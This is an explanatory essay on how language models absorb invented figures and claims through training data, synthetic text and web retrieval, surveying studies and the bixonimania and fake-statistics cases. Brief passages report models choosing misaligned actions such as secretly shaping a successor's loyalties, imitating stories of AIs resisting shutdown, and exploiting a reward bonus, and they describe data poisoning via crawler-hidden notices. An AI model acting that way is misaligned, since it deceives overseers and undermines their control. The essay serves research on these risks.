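| Edited with AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The prompted version called its inputs assumptions and explained each one, while the finetuned version presented its inputs as plain data. The precision of its $64,350 figure is not evidence of a source, even though it looks like a number from a university website. Its arithmetic was also unreliable, since 14 × 68 × $64,350 is $61,261,200 and the model wrote $61,281,200. The model could still have absorbed its inputs from the 40,000 documents, because a language model wrote those documents and could have added numbers that the description lacks. The 14 programmes might even derive from the 14 million trades.

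Asking a model the same question many times in different words gives a first indication of whether it absorbed a figure from the exercise or made it up. An absorbed figure should recur, while a made-up one should vary. The test is weak, because a model with no information may still give the same round number every time. Putting the same questions to an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on the exercise, would be more informative.

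Removing or relabelling a worked example in the training data could correct a figure that a model absorbed from it, but it would not stop a model from making up a number whenever it lacks one.

### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, one can check whether the number appears in it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo. The system compares an answer with the model's entire training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and highlights passages that match word for word. The search is feasible because the system keeps an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Looking up a phrase is therefore like finding a word in a dictionary, and checking an average answer takes about four and a half seconds.

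The user can open a matching document and read up to 500 tokens around the passage. For most documents from pretraining, the web address is also available. This context is usually enough to tell a textbook exercise from a meter reading, since the word "suppose" would be a sentence or two away, but it would often be too little for a novel. In one of the examples, OLMo correctly solves a competition problem, and a line of its working that ends in 210 matches the training data exactly. Models can therefore reproduce worked steps word for word, though 210 is a correct result rather than a hypothetical figure.

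The highlighting is poorly suited to short numerical phrases. The system keeps only the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of average length, so it might drop "900 kWh a day". It also cuts matches at full stops, and might treat the decimal point in $0.20 as one. Searching the underlying index directly for "900 kWh" would be more reliable.

Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, and each new name interrupted the match. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source first or near the top. A version of the pâtisserie exercise with the wording "900 kilowatt-hours daily" would cause the same difficulty.

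If careful searches of the training data in several wordings find no bakery with 900 kWh, the model probably fabricated or estimated the number. If the figure turns up only in exercises, the model may well have absorbed it from them, but Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a match caused the answer. Because round numbers are common, it helps to search for 700, 800 and 1,000 kWh as a control. If exercises contain those figures just as often, finding 900 is only weak evidence of absorption. Outsiders can't run these searches when a developer keeps its training data secret.

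### Tracing influence

Influence methods try to identify the documents that changed an answer's probability. They build on the earlier formula for "900", which compares the gradients of a training text and an answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a refined version, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion weights and its full training set of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and scales all gradients to the same length, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

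To check the rankings, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a highly ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Training on passages chosen by TrackStar raised that probability more than training on passages chosen by BM25, a long-established keyword method. But BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. The passages that state a fact are therefore not always the ones that influence the model's answer, though the two groups overlapped more in larger models and with more training.

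Some of the influential passages only strengthened the model's general expectations, such as which names are common or what type of answer fits a question. Similarly, if the model made up the 900, the top documents should be about electricity use or contain round numbers, and none should describe a bakery with that figure. If the model had absorbed the number, the exercises that contain it should rank near the top. This test could plausibly distinguish the two cases, but Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested facts such as which country a college is in, not invented quantities. Influence methods can also fail badly at scale. An older one scored 0.401 out of 1 at picking out the relevant sentences from about 300 candidates, but 0.001 with 19.6 million.

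*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions to compare reasoning questions with factual ones. Documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type, even when the numbers differed. This suggests that the model had learned the procedure from them, as a worked example is meant to teach. The influence of individual documents varied more for factual questions. The answer to a factual question such as "How much electricity do a bakery's ovens use?" might therefore depend heavily on a few documents, including an exercise that otherwise mainly helps the model learn to multiply.

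Influence scores are approximations, and a more direct test is missing. In a small experiment, researchers could continue pretraining two copies of an open model on data that differ only in the bakery exercise, which gives 900 kWh in one set and 700 kWh in the other. If each model later answers an ordinary question with the figure from its own exercise, the models have absorbed the figures. If both answer 800, they have estimated or fabricated it. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with and without "suppose", and with different numbers of copies of the exercise, to see whether either changes the result.

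## Inference from invented text, and trust in its source

Language models can draw conclusions from invented text, so a made-up figure may lead to answers that no document contains. Suppose a model has absorbed the bakery's 900 kWh a day and has read in a directory that a town has 50 bakeries. If a user asks how much electricity the town's bakery ovens use, the model could answer 45,000 kWh a day. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, in which a model answers a prompt using information from its training documents that the prompt does not contain. How far an invented claim spreads depends partly on how well models can do this, and partly on whether they give less weight to sources that have proved unreliable.

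### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested out-of-context reasoning with seven invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers finetuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their replies. They then gave it a prompt that named Pangolin, quoted a question in English and left room for Pangolin's reply. The prompt didn't mention German, so a reply in German would have to draw on the descriptions.

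At first the experiment failed. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with paraphrases such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. It reached 37% when they also included three other chatbots, with examples of those three at work. Examples without paraphrases didn't help. Varied wording had made a similar difference with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

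Results varied widely around the 37% average. GPT-3 always gave Quokka's stock phrase and supplied the right calling code about 60% of the time, but with the standard prompt it never answered in German as Pangolin. Even the smallest models could learn to recall almost perfectly what each chatbot does, but acting on the description was much harder for them.

In a harder version, the prompt referred to the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the AI assistant of a company called Latent. Some training documents said that Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, so the model had to combine the two. The best model scored 9%. Most of the success came from the German task, which GPT-3 performed on most questions with one wording of the prompt. It had failed the same task in the easier version, where the wording was different. A model that doesn't use an invented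 fact in one prompt may therefore still use it in another.

An invented description can also affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. The prompts asked Pangolin, in English, for a film review. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and any answer in German earned 10 more. A model that had learned the descriptions of Pangolin discovered the bonus and was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. A model trained on the same data without those descriptions never discovered it. Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking failed to steer later learning as intended. However, those documents had to override an association their model already had, whereas LLaMA-7B had no association that conflicted with Pangolin speaking German.

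### Conclusions that no document states

A model can also infer a fact from hints scattered across thousands of documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and "City 50337", a placeholder for Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised. The finetuned models named the unknown city correctly 56% of the time on average across Paris and four other cities. They could also often pick out a typical local dish, without writing out any reasoning.

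A likely reason is that the inference makes the training data easier to predict. The model has already learned roughly how far Paris is from Sydney or Lima. If it links "City 50337" to Paris, it can predict thousands of distances with one new association instead of storing each distance separately.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of hypothetical figures, the researchers finetuned models on the results of individual coin flips, then asked how likely each coin was to land heads. One test required telling a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.8, which takes at least 122 flips to do with 90% confidence. The models' answers were not very accurate, but models trained on the 0.8 coin gave more weight to 0.8 than models trained on the 0.7 coin did. The researchers could identify the coin from this weight alone for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

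A model could presumably do something similar with exercises that give different figures for a bakery's ovens. Even if it didn't firmly absorb any one figure, it could still absorb the range and answer "usually several hundred to a thousand or so", though no exercise had made that claim. This would do little harm if the exercise writers had chosen realistic values, but more if they had mostly chosen values that multiply easily. This is an extrapolation from the coin experiment, which used far more consistent data than textbooks contain.

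Putting the same examples in the prompt worked worse than finetuning on them, and GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. Lampinen and colleagues found the reverse for invented facts. However, the prompts held at most 200 examples, while training used thousands, and the researchers did not let the model reason step by step. They also call the ability "unreliable". Finetuned models could often state simple arithmetic functions like x + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complicated ones.

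### Combining two invented facts

Models are much worse at combining two invented facts. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made up people with names like BlissfulHarbor and FrostMirage and gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010. They finetuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights until it correctly answered more than 90% of questions about the individual facts. They then asked it questions that required combining two of those facts.

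| Facts | Question | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birth years of two people | Were they born in the same year? | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| One person's birth year, and a second person born in the same year | When was the second person born? | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| One person born in the same year as each of two others | Were the other two born in the same year? | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

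Placing the two facts next to each other in the training text raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Training on worked examples of the reasoning didn't help much either. The model improved on the first kind of question when Hu and colleagues trained it to write out both birth years before comparing them. But it still did no better than guessing on questions that required it to recall who shared a birth year with whom.

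A model can work out from a list of distances that "City 50337" is Paris but can't tell that two people were born in the same year, possibly because of what the invented material connects to. A single link to Paris connects "City 50337" to a large body of real knowledge and helps the model predict the training data. Two invented birth years connect only to each other, and comparing them does not make any training sentence easier to predict. The chatbot results fit this explanation, since acting as Aardvark takes one invented fact and a familiar skill, while the version with Latent takes two invented facts and had much lower scores.

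If this is right, an invented figure is more likely to contaminate answers by combining with real facts than with other inventions. Newer models may also be better at both kinds of combination. A reasoning model can recall the 900 kWh and write it down, do the same for the 50 bakeries, and then multiply the two. The limits that Hu and colleagues measured apply mainly to models that answer without writing out intermediate steps.

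### Recognising a described character

To some extent, models can also do the reverse and identify a chatbot from its behaviour. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. They finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots: Albatross, which answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl, which favours words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own previous replies were supposedly in German, and asked for its name.

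GPT-4o gave the name Pangolin more often after seeing the German replies than without them. It did poorly with the other two chatbots, and replies full of words beginning with vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini had trouble with all three names. Both models were better at describing how they had behaved, but they could do that just by reading the conversation.

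In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A copy that had already learned the description of Axolotl showed this pattern more strongly than a copy that had not. As with the German film reviews, the invented description made the behaviour easier to bring out through later training.

### Writing about AI and how models behave

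Real training data contain many descriptions of AI systems, from films about murderous computers to research papers about how AI might deceive its developers. Much of this material is fiction or speculation. A model that later receives the prompt "You are an AI assistant" could apply these descriptions to itself, much as GPT-3 applied the descriptions of Quokka.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models from scratch, instead of using finetuning as a substitute, as is usual. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. One version had ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with text about menacing non-human intelligences such as the computer HAL 9000. Two more versions had the ordinary data plus about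 1% invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, and behaved badly in one set and well in the other. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI has to design its successor and can secretly make the new model loyal to its own values. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the invented documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what the developers or users want.

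| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without | With matching documents, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad AI behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AI behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

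For the last column, the researchers trained the models further on conversations and preferences, then tested them with a prompt that described the models as helpful, honest and harmless. The models in the last two rows received their invented documents in a final billion tokens of training, half of which came from these documents.

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% could both come from models with no clear preference. The headline comparison for bad behaviour is therefore rather weak. The last two rows are better evidence, because 74% and 1% are far from chance in opposite directions. The effect also extended to scenarios with no matching documents. Invented accounts of what AI systems do can evidently change how a model acts when it is told that it is an AI.

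Chat training reduced these differences without removing them. Surprisingly, the model that had read about bad AI behaviour throughout pretraining afterwards chose the misaligned action less often than the model with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When the bad examples came at the end instead, the model remained worse than the ordinary one.

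The researchers also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but these reduced misaligned choices much less than the main set of documents did. The novels were mostly plot and scenery, and their situations had little in common with the test scenarios, whereas the researchers had written the main set with those scenarios in mind. The main set also contained science fiction. The result therefore doesn't show that the models discounted the novels because they were fiction.

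The study is also limited because Tice and colleagues could afford to train each version only once, and because a small model's choice between two written options may not predict what a capable agent would do. The results also concern the models' behavior rather than their beliefs. A model could learn that AI systems in stories resist shutdown, and imitate them, without treating any of the stories as true.

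### Learning which source to trust

In the examples so far, the invented text was the only source on its subject, or nothing suggested it was unreliable. Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when two sources disagree. They invented 60 more chatbots, with two conflicting descriptions of each, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. They then asked the finetuned GPT-3 what the remaining 20 chatbots do.

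When the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version for 98% of the new chatbots. The share was 100% when TechNews was right 90% of the time, 92% when it was right 75% of the time, and 60% when both outlets were equally reliable. The model had therefore learned from one group of chatbots which outlet to follow for another. However, it only had to state the descriptions, and early attempts to have it act on them were inconclusive.

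Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's record affects how much a model later learns from it. In their main experiments, they finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They gave each person an alias of random characters, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.

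Each definition linked an alias to a person and began with one of two source tags. The tags, like the aliases, were random strings, so the model had no prior information about their meaning. If the reliable tag was "qwerty", a definition linking the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra would read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Training had two stages.

1. The model trained on about 1,000 definitions with each tag, together with questions and answers that used the aliases. For the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person in the definition, so "What did xyz do?" had the answer "Queen". For the unreliable tag, they never fitted. If a definition said that "abc" was Socrates, the answers might describe someone who lived in Britain.
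2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, about 320 with each tag, without any questions. This time, all the definitions were correct.

Finally, the researchers asked questions about the new aliases. The model answered more of them correctly when the definition had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage had rewarded it for treating the tags differently. By the end, it could predict both kinds of definition about equally well, but it had learned more usable knowledge from those with the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from new text.

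They describe the effect as "small but significant". It was consistent across 20 repetitions, and the gap grew when they asked directly for a name, as in "What is the name of xyz?" The effect also depended on how informative the tags were. When each tag came before correct and incorrect definitions equally often, the model did not distinguish between the tags. When 95% of a tag's definitions were correct, or 95% were incorrect, the tag influenced the model more than whether a particular definition had fitted its answers.

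The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights and increased with size. It also appeared in a small network trained to read images of digits, so it isn't specific to language. But some results complicate the idea that the model had learned to trust one source. The model answered the direct questions about names better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, which disappeared when the model trained on all the data in a single stage.

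### How a tag changes what a model learns

The earlier formula for a training step implies that a definition teaches a model more about a question when their gradients are large and point in similar directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. Definitions that started with the reliable tag, a few random characters, had larger gradients that pointed more in the direction of the matching questions' gradients, so the model could learn more from them.

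The reason for this alignment is less certain. It may arise because training in small batches tends to favour weights for which the gradients of different examples agree. The effect weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, and it vanished when nearly all the data was in one batch. But large batches also made the model worse at everything, so this is weak evidence for the explanation.

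The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations to check whether it remembers each definition's tag and consults it when answering. With the standard word order, the probes could not identify which tag had come with an alias. So the model probably does not recall that a fact came from an unreliable source and then discard the fact. If that is right, asking a model where it learned something would reveal little, even when the source had affected how well it learned it.

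### Groups of truthful writers

Random tags are artificial, but real text contains many clues to its source, such as style, layout and the other claims it makes. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models use such clues to group writers. If writers who are right about medicine tend to resemble writers who are right about economics, a model can represent both as one truthful "persona". It could then predict what such a writer would say on another subject.

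They tested this on Alpaca, a small chat model, with questions that invite common misconceptions. Finetuning on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The model can't have learned the correct answers from the training questions, so it had presumably learned which kind of writer to imitate. It may instead have learned a shortcut, since many of the questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right reply. On a second set of misconceptions, finetuning on truthful answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while finetuning on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

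Joshi and colleagues found clearer evidence in a small artificial setting, where they trained a network on arithmetic by invented writers. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning. For example, the true meaning of a symbol might be addition, while unreliable writers used it for subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. When some writers were mostly right about every symbol and others mostly wrong, the network could predict how a writer would use a symbol that this writer had never used in training. When each writer was right about only some symbols, the network could not do this consistently.

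Probes could decode both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever writer it was imitating, so the network apparently computed both and then selected one. Similarly, the model that used the inverse cube law of gravity in its work could still identify the law as false.

Textbook authors are among the most reliable writers in any training corpus, but they often make up numbers for their examples. If large models sort writers in this way, they could be more likely to treat the bakery's 900 kWh as fact when the text looks like a textbook than when it looks like a forum post. The persona account concerns a writer's overall reliability, and none of these experiments tested how models treat a single statement that an otherwise careful writer marks with "suppose".

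### Why tags can work where warnings fail

A string of random characters can affect what a model absorbs, while a plain statement that a document is false often does not. The two kinds of experiment differ in the rest of their training data. In the tag experiment, questions contradicted about 1,000 definitions with one tag and confirmed about 1,000 with the other, so a model that treated the tags alike predicted the answers less well. In the disclaimer experiments, the training data did not contradict the claims, so ignoring the disclaimers did not make the model's predictions worse. Repetition can't explain the difference, since Slocum and colleagues put their warning on 40,000 documents about a single claim.

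Slocum and colleagues' model still absorbed false claims after being told in advance how researchers implant them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues never told their model that a tag was unreliable, but it learned this from the mismatched answers. Together, these results suggest that evidence about a source affects a model's learning more than statements about the source do, although the two teams used very different models and tests.

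Words with a familiar meaning may have some effect without such evidence. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The model was then better at naming the person behind an alias when the definition had used "is". But the wording made no difference on questions about that person, such as where he or she had lived, so the negation apparently didn't affect what the model inferred from the association.

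A learned tag also doesn't completely stop a model from absorbing a claim; it only reduces how much the model absorbs. Even in the first stage, where questions directly contradicted the definitions with the unreliable tag, those definitions pulled the model's answers slightly towards the wrong person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this happened simply because the alias and the name appeared next to each other.

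In principle, a model could learn during pretraining to treat "suppose" like a tag that marks unreliable text. Exercises about well-known subjects sometimes contain figures that other texts contradict, such as an absurdly cheap house. If a model learned from many such cases that numbers after "suppose" are a poor guide to other text, it might also learn less from the bakery exercise, even if it had seen no real figures for bakery ovens. This is the most hopeful implication of the tag experiments for hypothetical figures, because it would protect a model on the subjects it otherwise knows least about.

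Exercise writers usually choose believable numbers. If most houses in exercises cost about what real houses cost, figures after "suppose" predict other text fairly well, so training would do little to teach a model to discount them. A tag that was right half the time had no effect on Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model, and figures after "suppose" may be right more often than that.

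## Synthetic training data and invented material on the web

In the experiments so far, the researchers supplied the invented texts themselves, so they knew which ones their models had been given. Nobody outside the company that develops a commercial chatbot has a list of the invented texts it was given. An invented claim can get into the chatbot's answers in three ways. Someone may write it on a web page that a developer later collects for pretraining. Another language model may generate it in text that the developer produces for training, known as synthetic data. Or the chatbot may find it in a web search while answering, which is called retrieval.

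Web text and synthetic data change the model's weights if developers train on them. A retrieved page only becomes part of the prompt, so its effect starts and ends sooner.

| Route | Changes the weights? | Earliest effect on answers | Effect of deleting the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text collected for training | Yes | When a newly trained model comes out, usually months later | None on models already trained |
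| Synthetic data | Yes | When a newly trained model comes out | None on models already trained |
| Retrieval | No | Within hours or days of publication | The claim disappears from answers once the search system drops the page |

Machine-written text also reaches training data through the open web, without developers commissioning it. According to The Media Online (2026), the journalist Jean-Marc Manach found a single search-marketing professional who published thousands of articles a day, including invented stories about supermarkets selling carcinogenic meat. Manach also found human journalists repeating stories that AI-generated news sites had made up. A June 2026 post under Techdirt's *hallucinations* tag names five nonexistent experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as being from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Such pages lack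 the usual signs of invented material, such as the word "suppose", a disclaimer or a book cover, so even a careful reader has few clues that the content is false.

### The bixonimania case

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly darkens and irritates the eyelids of people who spend too long in front of screens. The team published two blog posts about it and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review.

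The papers contained many warnings that they were fake. In Feltman's interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that neither his university nor its city exists. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section says "This entire paper is made up" and describes the 50 participants as made up.

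Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises a report in *Nature* on what they said in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that it was "caused by excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that mentioned bixonimania by name, which can lead a model to treat the disease as real. Others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. A chatbot that brings up the name unprompted must have got it from a source, because the word is too unusual to guess.

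When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to the chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

The disease then entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024, described 250 real patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. It reports that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. Its discussion of screens also states that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". For this it cites the second fake preprint, whose title describes the study as having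 "an r-BS design".

This sentence does more damage than the preprint because it repeats the claim without any of the warnings and sits next to a genuine finding that makes it look reasonable. A model trained on the *Cureus* article gets the claim as a flat statement from a peer-reviewed source. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, which is plausible, though she gives no before-and-after measurement.

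The journal retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acknowledged "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease" in its retraction notice. By the time of the retraction, the article had been online for sixteen months, and copies made during that time carry no notice.

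### Did the chatbots learn the disease or look it up?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how training data shapes a model. She points to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been collecting web pages since 2007 and whose archive many developers use for pretraining. She adds that chatbots now also take in information from the internet in real time. The dates suggest that the early answers came from live web searches.

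| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| 26 April 2024 | First fake preprint |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | Second fake preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus* article cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | Retraction of the *Cureus* article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes its report |

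The chatbots gave their April answers at most six weeks after the first blog post. A developer normally needs many months to collect and filter new text, train a model on it and release the model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the disease by searching the web.

The dates also weaken the most quoted lesson of the case, that chatbots ignored a paper's statement that it was made up. The first preprint was less than a week old at the end of April, and the second did not exist yet. All the clues that Osmanovic Thunström lists are in the papers. The April answers may therefore rest mostly on the blog posts, and are poor evidence of how a chatbot treats a disclaimer.

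Later answers could have come from either route, but the small amount of text is still evidence against training. Two blog posts, two preprints and one journal article are far fewer than the 50 to 200 appearances that the rough forgetting threshold of Chang, Park and colleagues implies, though nobody has counted the copies.

In 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". When asked again a few days later, it described the disease as real, Tangermann writes. A model's weights change only when the company swaps in a new version. The answers more likely differed because ChatGPT searched the web on one occasion and not the other, because it found different pages, or because of the randomness in how it generates every answer.

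Outsiders usually can't tell which of these happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They* explains that chatbots do not search for every question. An automated system decides when a search is worth the time and cost, and the companies do not disclose how it works. The cleanest test is to switch search off and describe the symptoms again, because if the chatbot still gives the name, the name is stored in the model's weights.

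Models usually handle a warning well when it is in the prompt. If a chatbot did retrieve one of the preprints, it may have failed because the warning never reached its prompt. Search systems often pass on a summary or a few passages instead of a whole document, and these can easily omit a confession in the methods section. The same thing could happen to the bakery exercise if a system retrieved "Electricity costs $0.20 per kWh" without the sentence that begins with "Suppose".

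Since the *Nature* report, most web text about bixonimania describes it as invented, and several chatbots have begun to answer correctly. This fits the finetuning experiments, where a large amount of correct text seemed to be the best protection against egregious claims, but most invented claims never attract enough attention to generate that much correct text.

### A website of invented statistics

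A second case from 2026 involves numbers. Metehan Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, a company that helps businesses show up in chatbots' answers. As Yesilyurt (2026), in *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10*, describes, he crossed 300 topics in digital marketing with 200 countries and had a small OpenAI model write a page for each combination. Every page has five "key statistics", so the site started with about 300,000 of them. The instructions asked for "2026 projections based on industry trends", and nobody checked any of the results. (His later accounts give 50,000 pages, and a cost of about $50.)

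In an extreme version of the bakery problem, Yesilyurt put a notice on the homepage that the site was an experiment, but hid it from crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The page's code contained the notice only in encoded form. A browser decoded it for human visitors, while a crawler that read the code found an empty box.

Crawlers arrived within minutes. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot builds the index for ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a person's request calls for it. GPTBot made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. During one three-hour period, GPTBot made over 5,200 requests and ChatGPT-User made one.

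Seven months later, ChatGPT had opened the site's pages about 72,000 times in the previous 30 days while answering people's questions, according to *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026). Yesilyurt also reports finding his numbers in an investment note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article and an Indian business publication. More than 330 other websites link to the site. Google, by contrast, had almost stopped showing it after two updates to its search system, according to *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026).

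This is a vendor's account of its own experiment. Cornelißen points out that Yesilyurt's employer profits from companies' interest in AI answers, that the measurements come from Yesilyurt's own tools, and that he does not identify the academic article or the investment note. He looked only at ChatGPT. ChatGPT may also open a page without using it, and the people who cited the numbers could have found them without a chatbot. The account is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT kept retrieving pages of unchecked statistics long after Google had demoted them.

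It is unknown whether any of the numbers are now in a model's weights. GPTBot visited the pages, so OpenAI could have trained on them, though a quality filter may have removed them. The type of crawler does not show how OpenAI used a page, because OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both training and search if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot.

If the pages did enter the training data, a model would probably not retain most of the individual figures. Yesilyurt capped each page at 700 tokens, so the whole site holds at most 42 million tokens, or about three millionths of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Each figure appears on only one page about one country, so a model would forget it long before seeing it again. The model might still learn what the 200 pages on a topic have in common, such as the share of a marketing budget that firms typically spend on search.

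Citations could change this. In what Yesilyurt calls "citation laundering," a chatbot repeats a number, someone puts it in a report, and others cite the report. Each step makes the number look better supported and adds another text with different wording, which a model needs to learn the number in usable form. A number that a chatbot retrieves can therefore end up in training data. A figure that appeared once on Yesilyurt's site might appear a hundred times in the next crawl, with nothing connecting it to the site.

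### Textbooks and exercises written by models

Developers also train models on text invented for that purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi models, first released in 2023, partly on textbooks and exercises written by another language model. Synthetic text costs little to produce, and developers can use it to cover subjects and levels of difficulty that are scarce on the web.

Where the facts in synthetic text come from depends on how the developer makes it. One method is to have a model rewrite existing documents, as Lee, Huang and colleagues did with court opinions and case reports. The facts then come from the original, and a developer can throw out any rewrite that changes a number. The other method is to have a model write from an instruction alone, such as "write a word problem about electricity costs for 12-year-olds". This instruction doesn't supply the prices or quantities the problem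 needs, so the model has to make them up, and it will usually invent names as well.

A model given the same instruction a thousand times tends to write nearly the same exercise each time. To avoid this, developers can vary the topic, the reader and the setting, much as Yesilyurt crossed topics with countries. The exercises then differ in their names and wording, but their figures may still be unrealistic, or even the same from one exercise to the next.

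Developers have good ways to check the reasoning in an exercise, such as recomputing the arithmetic, running any code, or having a model solve the problem several times and keeping the exercise only if the solutions agree. The bakery exercise would pass all of these checks, because 900 × $0.20 × 30 is $5,400. It would also pass if the ovens used 9 kWh a day, or 9 million, with the answer changed to match. The checks test whether the answer follows from the premises, and the invented figures are in the premises. Asking another model whether the premises are plausible would catch the 9 million, but probably not a 900 that should be 600, particularly on a subject the second model knows little about.

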